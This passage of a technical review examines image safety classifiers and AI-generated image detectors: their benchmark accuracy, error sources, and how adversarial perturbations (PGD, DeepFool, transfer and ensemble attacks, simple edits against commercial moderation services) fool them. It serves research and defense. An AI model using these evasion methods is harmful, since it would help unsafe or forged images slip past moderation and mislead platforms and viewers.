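| Classifier | Sexual, real | Sexual, AI-generated | Violence, real | Violence, AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | – | – | 0.693 | 0.612 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 | 0.247 | 0.533 |
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 0.833 | 0.727 | – | – |
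| LAION's NSFW detector | 0.783 | 0.678 | – | – |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 | – | – |
| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 | 0.413 | 0.632 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.796 | 0.757 | 0.606 | 0.629 |
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 | 0.774 | 0.712 |

Q16, NudeNet and LAION's detector were trained on real images, and all three did worse on AI-generated images in these categories. MultiHeaded was trained only on AI-generated images and did better on them. Training data can't fully explain these differences, because LLaVA also did much better on AI-generated images. Unsafe images made up 44% of the AI-generated half and 36% of the real half. The higher share by itself tends to raise F1 on the AI-generated half, although the shares differ between categories.

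Hateful images were the hardest for most of the classifiers. Q16 had the best F1 at 0.533, while GPT-4V scored 0.423. Q16 missed 31% of the hateful images and wrongly flagged 17% of the harmless ones. GPT-4V missed only 14% but wrongly flagged 43%. These figures imply that only about 15% of the images in this group were hateful, so even a modest false positive rate produces more false alarms than correct flags. Q16's F1 of 0.533 is therefore better than it looks beside its 0.648 for violence. The misses are still worrying, because both classifiers passed the same 58 hateful images, including some with neo-Nazi and antisemitic symbols.

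Qu and colleagues grouped the classifiers' errors on AI-generated pictures by similarity to find out what caused them. Two features recurred: artistic styles, such as painted nudity or painted fight scenes, and grids of several pictures. The team then made painted and grid versions of unsafe photographs that NudeNet, Q16 or LAION's detector had classified correctly. The stronger the style and the larger the grid, the fewer versions the classifiers got right. Only 17 originals and their 153 variations passed a manual check that the content was unchanged, so the test supports the idea that these features cause errors but doesn't measure how common such errors are.

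Grids probably cause errors partly because of resolution. A CLIP model that takes images 224 pixels wide has only 56 pixels of width for each picture in a four-by-four grid. Painted nudity is a different problem because people disagree about whether it is unsafe. Qu and colleagues decided that a picture's form does not affect its safety. A museum would probably decide otherwise for its website, and some of these errors would then count as correct classifications.

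### What small perturbations do

For the robustness test, Qu and colleagues drew 500 images that a classifier had judged correctly, perturbed them, and repeated this with two more samples. The budget was ε = 0.01, or about 2.5 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. They used random noise and three attacks with full access to the weights. FGSM (the fast gradient sign method) takes a single step, PGD took up to 100 small ones, and DeepFool repeatedly looks for the shortest route to the boundary between the two verdicts. These are the robust accuracies on real images:

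| Classifier | Noise | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 1.000 | 0.497 | 0.002 | 0.170 | 0.417 |
| MultiHeaded | 1.000 | 0.707 | 0.001 | 0.321 | 0.507 |
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 1.000 | 0.603 | 0.000 | 0.047 | 0.413 |
| LAION's NSFW detector | 0.999 | 0.603 | 0.001 | 0.423 | 0.507 |
| NudeNet | 1.000 | 0.105 | 0.000 | 0.092 | 0.299 |
| LLaVA | 0.945 | 0.784 | 0.712 | 0.458 | 0.725 |
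| InstructBLIP | 0.995 | 0.621 | 0.472 | 0.163 | 0.563 |

Noise of this size changed almost none of the CLIP-based classifiers' predictions, but PGD reversed nearly all of them. Under PGD, Q16 kept one in 500 of its correct predictions. On AI-generated images, the four CLIP-based classifiers kept between 0% and 0.1% of theirs.

Qu and colleagues compared the classifiers mainly by the averages in the last column, which run from 0.36 to 0.51 for the CLIP-based ones once AI-generated images are included. Q16's average is (1.000 + 0.497 + 0.002 + 0.170) / 4 = 0.417, of which the noise test contributes 0.25. A classifier with the same noise score would average 0.25 even if it failed on every attacked image. Averaging over attacks is also misleading because an attacker doesn't pick a method at random. The lowest number in each row is the relevant one, and even that overstates robustness, since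 an attacker can try several methods on the same image.

Qu and colleagues used these averages to support one of the benchmark's main findings, that building a classifier on a large pretrained model such as CLIP makes it more robust than training a small one from scratch. NudeNet, which was trained from scratch, had the lowest average. The difference disappears under PGD. NudeNet scored 0.000 on real images and 0.003 on AI-generated ones, and the second score is marginally better than that of any CLIP-based classifier on AI-generated images. CLIP does seem to help against a crude one-step attack, but an attacker who can run one could also run a multi-step attack such as PGD.

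### Whether vision-language models are sturdier

LLaVA kept a robust accuracy of 0.712 under PGD on real images and 0.587 on AI-generated ones. This looks like a large improvement, which is surprising because LLaVA also uses CLIP's image encoder. A perturbation that corrupts the embedding also corrupts the language model's input.

The figures suggest that PGD was not working properly on these models. Under the same limit, DeepFool cut robust accuracy to 0.458 for LLaVA and 0.163 for InstructBLIP. PGD was allowed the same perturbations, so a well-tuned PGD should have lowered accuracy about as much, as it did on all the CLIP-based classifiers. On LLaVA it barely beat the one-step attack. The true robust accuracy can't be much above the lowest value that any attack reached, so PGD's 0.712 overstates LLaVA's robustness.

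The likely cause is that the attack didn't directly optimise for the outcome the test measured. With a CLIP-based classifier, PGD can directly target the score that decides the verdict. But LLaVA answers in sentences, so Qu and colleagues had PGD raise the probability of a fixed reply, such as "unsafe", and then had the separate language model decide whether the actual reply meant safe or unsafe. Some other reply might have been the easiest way to change that decision, but the attack never aimed for it. There are no robustness figures for GPT-4V, because these attacks need the model's weights, which OpenAI doesn't share with outsiders.

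Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, used an attack better matched to its target. Their guard model, from Meta, is fine-tuned to label requests to a chatbot, or the chatbot's replies, as safe or unsafe. Its answer begins with one of those two words, so PGD could directly raise the probability of "safe". The test used 100 harmful conversations whose prompts contained an image. The model labeled 21% of the prompts safe without an attack, and 70% with image changes of up to 8/255, about three times the UnsafeBench budget.

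With no limit on the changes to the image, the figure rose only to 82%. The attack didn't change the prompt's text, which was probably enough for the model to flag the request in the remaining cases. Tampering with the image mattered much less when the model judged the chatbot's reply instead, since most of the evidence is in the reply. Misses rose from 6% to 22% at 8/255 and to 27% with no limit.

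Vision-language models may well be harder to fool than a linear probe on CLIP. Llama Guard 3 Vision caught 30% of harmful prompts at three times the attack budget that reduced Q16's detection rate to almost zero. But it received text as well as the image, and a model that catches only 30% of harmful prompts is a weak barrier. Chi and colleagues said the model is meant for ordinary use and is not immune to attack. They recommended checking both prompts and replies, and adding adversarial training.

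### PerspectiveVision

Qu and colleagues also built a classifier, PerspectiveVision, by fine-tuning LLaVA on 80% of the UnsafeBench images. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Users can choose which of the 11 categories count as unsafe. On the remaining 20% of the images, PerspectiveVision reached an F1 of 0.844, compared with 0.717 for GPT-4V. A set of CLIP probes trained on the same images scored slightly higher, at 0.859.

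The argument for the larger model is that it does better on images from other datasets. Qu and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.836 over five such datasets, compared with 0.830 for GPT-4V and 0.752 for the CLIP probes. The plain means of the five scores they list are lower (0.815, 0.789 and 0.703) but in the same order. CLIP with learned prompts, the method behind Q16, comes to 0.802.

A bigger problem is that three of the five datasets, as the appendix describes them, contain only unsafe images, so a classifier that flagged everything would score a perfect 1 on them. Only the other two can reveal false alarms. PerspectiveVision scored 0.675 on one and 0.557 on the other, which consists of the images used to train Q16. CLIP with learned prompts did better on the Q16 images, scoring 0.623.

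At ε = 0.01, PerspectiveVision's robust accuracy on UnsafeBench images was 0.926 under PGD and 0.936 under DeepFool. On a separate set of AI-generated images, it was 0.886 and 0.884. The fine-tuning was a single pass over unperturbed images, yet it appears to have doubled LLaVA's accuracy under DeepFool.

The robustness could be real, since training on the exact task may have moved most images far from the boundary between the verdicts. But the same result would appear if fine-tuning had only made the attack less effective. Qu and colleagues kept the attack setup that had already worked poorly on LLaVA, although the fine-tuned model answers in a new format, a verdict followed by a category. Fine-tuning can also make a model so certain of its answer that the gradients shrink to almost nothing and give PGD little guidance, even though harmful perturbations still exist.

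Three more experiments would show whether PerspectiveVision is as robust as the 0.926 figure suggests. The first would attack the difference between the probabilities of the two verdicts, as Chi and colleagues in effect did. The second would raise the perturbation budget until the attacker can replace the whole picture. PerspectiveVision relies only on the picture, so its robust accuracy should then fall to about zero, and if it doesn't, the attack is faulty. The third would perturb images to disrupt the CLIP features that LLaVA receives, without involving the language model. Until someone reports such tests, 0.926 is an upper limit on robustness under the budget tested, and the true value may be much lower.

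### Safety classifiers of 2025 and 2026

Many newer safety classifiers are built on vision-language models. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes several, including SafeQwen2.5-VL and Meta's Llama Guard 4. SafeQwen2.5-VL adds a small classifier for 20 kinds of harmful image to a general-purpose model. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and classifies text and images together.

*ShieldGemma 2* (ShieldGemma Team, 2025) presents a Google model that takes a written policy and an image and predicts whether the image violates the policy. The model's score is computed from the probabilities of the answers "Yes" and "No", so users can set their own threshold, as they could with a linear probe. The model's F1 was 0.886 on Google's own test images for sexual content. On UnsafeBench it was 0.642, ahead of GPT-4o mini (0.571) and LlavaGuard, another open guard model (0.421). Google generated its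 test images with the same pipeline that supplied some of its training data, so the UnsafeBench result is probably a better guide to how the model performs on other images.

Before testing on UnsafeBench, the team relabelled the relevant images under Google's policies, which forbid explicit sexual acts and gratuitous gore but allow much else. This left so few unsafe images for violence and dangerous content that the team scored those categories mainly by false positive rate instead of F1. Google's policies allowed much of what Qu and colleagues had labelled unsafe, and a better classifier could not remove that disagreement.

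The team calls its model robust and part of its training data adversarial. The adversarial data consists of borderline images generated from prompts that an earlier classifier had misjudged. The team reports no tests with pixel perturbations.

Newer systems are also vulnerable. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that small computed changes can make four open guard models reject harmless images, although changes made for one model rarely worked on another. In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial moderation services, one built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and found that simple edits requiring no knowledge of the system could get unsafe images past all three. They concluded that replacing older classifiers with large general models does not by itself make moderation reliable, and that a moderation service should be one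 of several layers of protection.

Even without an attack, these models can misjudge the safety of images whose content they identify correctly. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) tested three open vision-language models on 60 pairs of images, each with one safe and one unsafe image, and separately tested whether the models could tell what each image showed. In total, the models wrongly passed unsafe images 78 times. In 61 of those cases, the model had correctly answered the question about the image's content, so the error came in deciding whether that content was dangerous. A better image encoder would not have fixed most of these mistakes.

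### When the classifier is the measure of success

Safety research still relies on the older classifiers. In *SafeR-CLIP*, Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025) retrained CLIP to move the embeddings of unsafe inputs towards those of harmless inputs with a similar meaning. They put the new text encoder into Stable Diffusion and generated images from 4,700 risky prompts, using NudeNet to judge sexual content and Q16 for everything else. The average unsafe score fell from 37.1 to 16.0, compared with 16.1 for an earlier method, Safe-CLIP.

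The reliability of such numbers depends on the classifiers' errors. Qu and colleagues calculated an F1 of 0.665 for Q16 combined with NudeNet, on the categories the two cover. If precision and recall were equal, about a third of the flagged images would be harmless, and the classifiers would miss about a third of the unsafe ones.

Let u be the true share of unsafe pictures, t the share of unsafe pictures that the classifier flags, and f the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. The measured share is then

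m = u·t + (1 − u)·f.

Q16's results on hateful images give a true-positive rate of t = 0.694 and a false-positive rate of f = 0.166. A generator that never produced anything hateful would therefore still have a measured rate of 16.6%. (The false-positive rate may be lower in practice, because the harmless images in UnsafeBench came from searches for unsafe ones.) Suppose a new method cuts the true rate of hateful images from 40% to 10%. The measured rate falls from 37.7% to 21.9%, which still ranks the two generators correctly but makes a reduction of three-quarters look like one of about two-fifths.

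The ranking of generators can be wrong if t or f differs between them. Q16 tends to miss violence in an artistic style. If a safety method makes pictures look more like paintings, t might drop from 0.694 to, say, 0.4. With 40% of the pictures still unsafe, the measured rate would fall from 37.7% to 26.0%, and the researchers would report progress that had not happened. Under these conditions, a difference as small as the one between 16.0 and 16.1 is meaningless, and Yousaf and colleagues sensibly described the two methods as equally safe. They argued for the new one because it preserved more of CLIP's general accuracy.

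Yousaf and colleagues also used NudeNet and Q16 to choose the unsafe pictures for a new benchmark of 1,000 examples. Such a benchmark leaves out unsafe pictures that the classifiers miss, so a method that fails on those pictures can still score well.

Using a second classifier is a simple precaution. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared image generators built on multimodal language models with diffusion models, the family that includes Stable Diffusion. Both a moderation API and MultiHeaded rated the language-model-based generators as more likely to produce unsafe images. This agreement supports the ranking, provided that the two classifiers don't make the same mistakes, but it doesn't establish how often either kind of generator actually produces unsafe images.

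For that, researchers need people to label a random sample of pictures from each generator. The labels give t and f, and the true rate follows from

u = (m − f) / (t − f).

In the example above, a measured 21.9% becomes (0.219 − 0.166) / (0.694 − 0.166), or 10%. Each generator requires a separate sample, because a change in style can change both error rates.

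## CLIP-based detectors of AI-generated images in laboratory tests

Unlike a safety classifier, which judges what a picture shows, a detector of AI-generated images has to judge how the picture was made. In 2023, Ojha and colleagues introduced a detector that uses a linear probe on CLIP embeddings, which later papers call UnivFD. It worked well enough to become a standard detector, even though CLIP learns from captions. Captions seldom mention how a picture was made, so a generated photo of a dog can match the same caption as a real one. Other researchers have since built more accurate detectors on CLIP and tested how easily such detectors are fooled by computed perturbations.

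### Why UnivFD leaves CLIP frozen

Most earlier detectors were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture. One was the GAN-trained detector that missed nearly all images from newer generators in the tests by Ojha and colleagues. Its developers trained it on 360,000 real images and 360,000 images from ProGAN, an early GAN.

Ojha and colleagues suggested that the network could succeed in training by detecting a repeating pattern that some GANs leave in the fine detail of their images, without learning what real photographs have in common.

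CLIP can't specialise in this way if its weights are frozen. To check this, Ojha and colleagues also trained CLIP's whole image network on the ProGAN data. Its accuracy then averaged 60.6% over 19 test sets, compared with 64.7% for the convolutional network and 81.4% for the linear probe on the frozen network. CLIP's pretraining also mattered, since probes on frozen networks trained only on ImageNet did not generalise.

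An even simpler method, which needs no training, finds the most similar training images by cosine similarity and copies their label. With nine neighbours, it averaged 84.3%. Frozen features also kept their advantage when training used diffusion images and testing used GAN images. The probe's average precision, a measure of how well the scores rank generated images above real ones, was 97.3%, against 60.2% for a convolutional network trained on the same data.

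Some of UnivFD's remaining errors came from its threshold. On images from one older generator, IMLE, its average precision was 99.0% but its accuracy was only 72.0%. The probe ranked nearly all the generated images above the real ones, but the threshold that suited ProGAN did not suit IMLE. Adjusting the threshold for a new generator requires sample images from it, which a platform may not have when the images start to arrive.

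### Intermediate layers and reconstructed photographs

CLIP's image network is a stack of processing blocks, and UnivFD uses only the output of the last one. That output mainly describes the picture's content, while earlier blocks keep more of the fine detail in which generators leave traces. In *Leveraging Representations from Intermediate Encoder-blocks for Synthetic Image Detection*, Koutlis and Papadopoulos (2024) therefore took a vector from every block and trained a small network to weigh and combine them, while keeping CLIP frozen.

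Koutlis and Papadopoulos's detector, RINE, averaged 91.5% accuracy over 20 test sets, compared with 80.9% for UnivFD. Training took about eight minutes on one graphics card. They seem to have chosen among many settings based on results on the test sets, so the true gain may be somewhat smaller.

*DRCT* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) changed the training images instead. It passed real photographs through a diffusion model, which added noise to each one and then removed it. The reconstructions looked almost the same as the originals but carried subtle traces of the model. The detector was trained to separate the reconstructions, labelled as generated, from the originals. Since a photograph and its reconstruction show the same thing, the detector can't tell them apart by their content.

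With this training, UnivFD's accuracy on images from eight generators rose from 67.7% to 88.0%. Without it, UnivFD did worse than two older detectors, which scored 70.7% and 72.8% after Chen and colleagues trained them on the same Stable Diffusion images. The advantage that Ojha and colleagues found for frozen CLIP features evidently depends on the training and test images.

Developers still use the basic method. *SSAFE* (2026) puts a linear probe on a newer frozen encoder, PE-Core, and focuses on choosing good training images. *Brought a Gun to a Knife fight* (2025) found that simple detectors on recent encoders beat specialised ones by more than 20% on images collected from the internet. It also suggested that the encoders' pretraining data may have included AI-generated images. If that is the main reason these detectors succeed, they may do worse on images from generators released later.

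### Attacks on both families of detector

Researchers had shown that detectors of AI-generated images were fragile before CLIP existed. Carlini and Farid attacked a leading convolutional detector in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (2020). Their white-box attack cut the detector's AUROC from 0.95 to 0.0005, and their black-box attack, which had no access to the detector, cut it to 0.22.

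De Rosa, Guillaro and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of CLIP for AI-generated Image Detection*, tested whether CLIP-based detectors were more robust than convolutional ones. They trained four detectors of each type on the same images. Two of the CLIP-based detectors followed the UnivFD method, and the other two used encoders that the team had retrained for detection. The test used 1,000 real photographs and 1,000 images from a diffusion model, with perturbations of two sizes. The typical change to a pixel value, on the 0–255 scale, was below about 4 for the smaller perturbation and 8 for the larger.

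Three of the four white-box attacks succeeded on every image against every detector in both families, at both sizes. The fourth adds the same perturbation to every image, which is a much harder way to attack, but it still succeeded more than 70% of the time.

Transfer attacks were much less successful when the surrogate and the target came from different families. Within the convolutional family, perturbations transferred well among three of the four detectors but poorly from those three to the fourth, which shrinks the image in its first layer while the others keep it at full resolution. One of the three uses a different type of convolutional network, ConvNeXt, so in this case the treatment of fine detail mattered more than the network type.

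De Rosa and colleagues also found that perturbations computed on CLIP-based detectors could make convolutional detectors accept generated images as real, which is usually what an attacker wants. Perturbations computed on convolutional detectors mainly made CLIP-based detectors label real photographs as generated, and only when the perturbations were strong enough to distort the image noticeably.

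When De Rosa and colleagues repeated the test with ProGAN images, attacks transferred between families in up to 46% of cases at the smaller size and up to 64% at the larger. Such rates could easily be enough for a forger with many images to post, so the "very limited transferability" they describe does not mean the detectors are safe.

### Why perturbations often stay within a family

De Rosa and colleagues averaged the frequency spectra of 1,000 perturbations for real images and 1,000 for generated ones. A frequency spectrum shows how strongly each wave pattern contributes to an image. Low frequencies describe broad changes in brightness across the image, and high frequencies describe changes from one pixel to the next.

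Perturbations against convolutional detectors were strongest at medium to high frequencies and about equally strong in all directions. Those against CLIP-based detectors were strongest at medium to low frequencies, and their spectra had a clear cross shape. The cross comes from CLIP's first processing step, which cuts the image into square blocks 14 or 16 pixels wide. The convolutional detector that shrinks its input was again the exception, with perturbations at lower frequencies than those against the other three. Shrinking removes fine detail, so changing that detail does little to help an attack.

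The sum g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …, which approximates the shift in a judge's score, can run over frequencies instead of pixel values. Apart from a constant factor, it equals

|G₁||Δ₁| cos θ₁ + |G₂||Δ₂| cos θ₂ + …,

where |Gₖ| is the strength of the gradient at frequency k, |Δₖ| is the strength of the perturbation there, and θₖ measures how far the two waves are out of step. If a perturbation is strong only at frequencies where the target's gradient is weak, every term is small and the score hardly moves. Sharing frequencies doesn't guarantee transfer, however, because the waves also have to line up.

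A second experiment supported this explanation. De Rosa and colleagues removed high frequencies from the test images and compared a CLIP-based detector with a similar convolutional one. The CLIP-based detector did best when it received only frequencies up to 0.2 (presumably in cycles per pixel, where 0.5 is the maximum). The convolutional detector needed frequencies up to 0.3 to perform about as well. *Raising the Bar of AI-generated Image Detection with CLIP* (2023) had already found that CLIP features are largely independent of low-level traces and suggested combining CLIP-based detectors with traditional ones.

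Combining the two detectors should make detection more accurate on ordinary images, but it offers less protection against an attacker who targets both. Suppose their gradients have the same size at every pixel value but unrelated signs. The signs then agree at about half the pixel values by chance. The attacker changes these values to move both scores, and splits the remaining changes evenly between the two detectors so that their effects cancel. Each score moves half as far as under an attack on that detector alone. On a typical CLIP input of 150,528 pixel values, this is still about 194 times the effect of random noise.

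The effect on each detector falls slowly as more detectors are attacked at once. With seven unrelated detectors, deciding by majority vote whether to raise or lower each pixel value keeps 31% of the full effect on each, or about 121 times the effect of noise. Real gradients vary in size, so these figures are only a guide.

### How RAID was built

Eddoubi and colleagues created RAID, a benchmark of perturbed images, by attacking several detectors at once. They started with 4,800 real images from a LAION dataset and used each image's caption to generate one image with each of four models, DeepFloyd IF and three versions of Stable Diffusion. This gave them 24,000 real and generated images. They also matched each generated image's file format and compression to those of its real counterpart, so that a detector couldn't succeed just by using those differences.

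They then perturbed every image with three attack methods at three budgets, 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255, producing 216,000 adversarial images. The perturbations were designed to increase the average error of seven detectors. UnivFD, RINE and a version of DRCT use CLIP. The other four are convolutional: a version of DRCT built on ConvNeXt, a detector that Wang and colleagues published in 2020, one by Corvi and colleagues that keeps more fine detail, and one by Cavia and colleagues that scores patches of 9 × 9 pixels separately.

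Most of the published versions did badly on the unaltered images. UnivFD had an AUROC of 0.68, and Wang's and Cavia's detectors scored slightly below 0.5. Eddoubi and colleagues suspected that the recompression and the unfamiliar images caused this. They retrained UnivFD and the detectors of Wang, Corvi and Cavia on images from the same source as the test set, which raised UnivFD's AUROC to 0.95. RAID's results for these four detectors are therefore for the retrained versions.

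### Transfer among the seven detectors

The table gives the AUROC of each detector at ε = 16/255. Each row names the detector on which Eddoubi and colleagues computed the perturbations, and each column names the detector they tested. For the last row, they computed the perturbations on all the detectors except the one under test.

| Perturbations computed on | UnivFD | RINE | DRCT (CLIP) | DRCT (ConvNeXt) | Corvi | Wang | Cavia |
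|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| UnivFD | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| RINE | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| DRCT (CLIP) | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| DRCT (ConvNeXt) | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Corvi | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
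| Wang | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| Cavia | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| The other six together | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

(The percentage drops that Eddoubi and colleagues report imply slightly lower starting values, such as 0.91 for UnivFD.)

Perturbations computed on UnivFD alone reduce RINE to 0.06 and the CLIP version of DRCT to 0.03, while Corvi's and Wang's detectors stay at 0.93. Shared training data can't explain this pattern, because Eddoubi and colleagues had retrained UnivFD on the same images as Corvi's and Wang's detectors, whereas RINE and DRCT kept their original weights. UnivFD shares its encoder with RINE and DRCT, and that seems to matter far more than the training images or the layers on top.

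Some perturbations also transfer between families. Those computed on CLIP-based detectors reduce the ConvNeXt version of DRCT to between 0.43 and 0.71. Transfer can also work in only one direction. Perturbations computed on Corvi's detector reduce the ConvNeXt version of DRCT to 0.08, but those computed on the ConvNeXt version leave Corvi's detector at 0.89.

Attacks built on convolutional detectors weaken RINE more than UnivFD. Perturbations generated using the Corvi and Wang detectors lower RINE's AUROC by 41% and 35%, but UnivFD's by only 10% and 7%. A likely reason is that RINE's use of CLIP's earlier blocks, which made it more accurate, also makes it sensitive to the fine detail that these attacks change. The comparison is imperfect because Eddoubi and colleagues retrained UnivFD but not RINE.

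An attacker who doesn't know the target's family can use the ensemble, which lowers every detector to between 0.02 and 0.36. This includes Corvi's and Wang's detectors, which perturbations from CLIP-based detectors barely affected. A single surrogate can do better, but choosing it well requires knowing something about the target. Perturbations from Corvi's detector alone reduce Wang's to 0.01, compared with 0.26 for the ensemble.

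The last row only partly tests unfamiliar targets, because the ensemble still contained detectors similar to some of those left out. When Eddoubi and colleagues left out UnivFD, two other detectors with a CLIP encoder remained. When they left out Wang's detector, Corvi's closely related one remained. Cavia's patch-based detector has no such close relative among the seven, and it kept the highest AUROC, at 0.36. It is not robust, though, since a white-box attack reduced its AUROC to 0.00.

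The attacks could also have been stronger. White-box attacks on RINE left it with an AUROC of 0.03 at a budget of 8/255, 0.05 at 16/255 and 0.07 at 32/255. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so RINE's true worst-case AUROC at the two larger budgets must be lower than the table shows. Another of RAID's attack methods also transferred better at small budgets, lowering AUROC by 85.7% on average at 8/255, compared with 70.6% for the PGD method used for the table.

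Eddoubi and colleagues found similar weaknesses when they repeated the ensemble test with images from 11 generators beyond the original four. At 16/255, the seven detectors' average AUROCs, which had ranged from 0.74 to 0.99, fell to between 0.02 and 0.46.

### Detectors that played no part in building RAID

Eddoubi and colleagues then tested nine detectors outside the ensemble. Five were recent detectors that other researchers had trained, and four were linear probes that the team trained on frozen encoders. Two of these encoders were versions of DINOv2, which learns from images without captions. The other two were ViT-Tiny, a very small vision transformer, and CoDE, which came from earlier work on detecting generated images.

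| Detector | Unperturbed | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniAID | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| DDA | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| DDD | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| AIDE | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Effort | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Probe on CoDE | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Probe on DINOv2 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Probe on DINOv2 with registers | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
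| Probe on ViT-Tiny | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

OmniAID and DDA did worst. At 16/255, OmniAID's score fell from 0.78 to 0.15 and DDA's from 0.93 to 0.34, so both ranked most perturbed images the wrong way round. Eddoubi and colleagues don't say which encoders these two detectors use, so it is unclear from their results whether a shared encoder was responsible.

The probes on DINOv2 lost much less, ending at 0.73 and 0.75. This doesn't show that DINOv2 resists attack, because no detector in the ensemble uses it and so the attack never used its gradient. Corvi's and Wang's detectors appeared just as robust against perturbations generated using CLIP-based detectors, but white-box attacks reduced both to 0.00.

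The size of the loss also suggests that the perturbations acted on DINOv2 much like random noise. The two probes lost 14.7% and 12.6% of their AUROC at 16/255, while the original seven detectors lost between 9.8% and 15.9% from noise alone. The probe on ViT-Tiny lost 14.2%, and such a small network is unlikely to be unusually robust. A fair test would compute perturbations on DINOv2 itself. Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026) found in *Backbone is All You Need* that an attacker who knows only a detector's frozen encoder can often do nearly as much damage as one with full access.

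Even the probes' loss in performance would matter in practice. If the scores of real and generated images follow two bell curves of equal width, and the threshold flags 1% of real images, a detector with an AUROC of 0.85 catches about 19% of generated images. At an AUROC of 0.73, it catches about 7%.

### Reading a RAID score

RAID's AUROCs are very low partly because it perturbs real images as well as fakes. Someone might perturb a genuine photograph to discredit it, but a forger usually alters only the fakes, which are easier to detect when the real images are left unperturbed.

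The bell-curve assumption gives a rough idea of how much easier. UnivFD's AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.12 under the ensemble attack. If real and generated images contributed equally to that fall, perturbing only the generated ones would leave an AUROC of about 0.59. At a 1% false positive rate, UnivFD would then catch about 2% of generated images, down from 50% before the attack. It would be nearly useless at an AUROC of 0.59 as well as at 0.12.

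The larger budgets change images noticeably. Eddoubi and colleagues found that SSIM, a similarity score that is 1 for identical images, averaged 0.85 at 8/255, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255. They describe the two larger budgets as worst cases and don't call the perturbations imperceptible. They still recommend that developers report results at 16/255 and 32/255, because transfer attacks often need budgets that large. Results at 8/255 are also relevant to developers worried about forgeries that people won't notice. At that budget, the ensemble still reduced the seven detectors' scores to between 0.05 and 0.45.

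RAID's images are also small crops, 256 pixels on a side, stored without lossy compression. Such compression would weaken the perturbations, especially against CLIP-based detectors. RAID's original generators are now old, and Eddoubi and colleagues acknowledge that the set needs regular updates. *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (2024) examines four detectors, including UnivFD and both versions of DRCT, with practical use in mind.

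The RAID paper describes its test as necessary but not sufficient. A detector that fails on RAID's fixed images, which were made without access to that detector, will almost certainly fail against an attacker who studies it. Passing may only mean that the detector is unlike the seven in the ensemble. Developers might also train on RAID's perturbations, and their detectors could then learn to recognise those perturbations and score well without resisting new ones.

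### Detectors that use reconstruction error

Some detectors measure how well a generator can reproduce an image instead of relying on CLIP's embedding. They pass the image through all or part of a diffusion model and compare the output with the original. The model usually reproduces generated images more accurately than real photographs, so a small difference suggests that the image is fake. These detectors need a reconstruction, or a faster substitute for one, for every image they judge, whereas DRCT uses reconstructions only as training examples.

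Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Fragile Reconstruction*, tested three such methods, DIRE, LaRE² and AEROBLADE. They fitted each method separately to four generators, including the newer FLUX, for a total of 12 detectors. A white-box attack at 8/255 reduced the accuracy of all 12 to nearly zero. Adversarial training gave little protection, as did purification, which adds noise to an image and uses a diffusion model to clean it. Jiang and colleagues attribute the failure to reconstruction errors being so small that even a slight perturbation can swamp them.

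They also computed perturbations on a detector that used a different method from the target, and averaged the results over every pairing of training generators. Accuracy fell to between 49% and 52%. This shows that the weakness isn't confined to a single method, but these figures don't measure how many fakes would get through. Half the test images were real and half generated, so a detector that labels every image the same way scores exactly 50%. AEROBLADE averaged 50.00% with no variation, which suggests that it did this. It would get the same score whether it called every image real and let every fake through, or called every image generated and rejected all the real ones too.

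## Detectors on social media images and in commercial services

Attacks that fool detectors in the laboratory might not work in practice. RAID's images reach the detector exactly as the researchers saved them, but a social network usually shrinks and recompresses an upload, which might erase a faint perturbation. The researchers could also download the detectors they attacked, while a company that sells detection keeps its model private. An outsider can't compute that model's gradients or even find out what kind of network it is.

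In *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (2024, revised 2026), Mavali and colleagues attacked four public detectors and put the images through a simulated social media upload. They then tried the strongest attack on Hive, a commercial service.

### Imitating an upload

The four detectors were UnivFD, the CLIP and ConvNeXt versions of DRCT, and the convolutional detector by Corvi and colleagues. All four were trained on images made with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The test used 1,500 images, half real, from three collections. Synthbuster pairs uncompressed photographs with generated counterparts. Chameleon contains generated images that people had mistaken for real ones, along with photographs from online archives. The third set combined images from OpenAI's GPT-4o with photographs from the same source as Synthbuster's.

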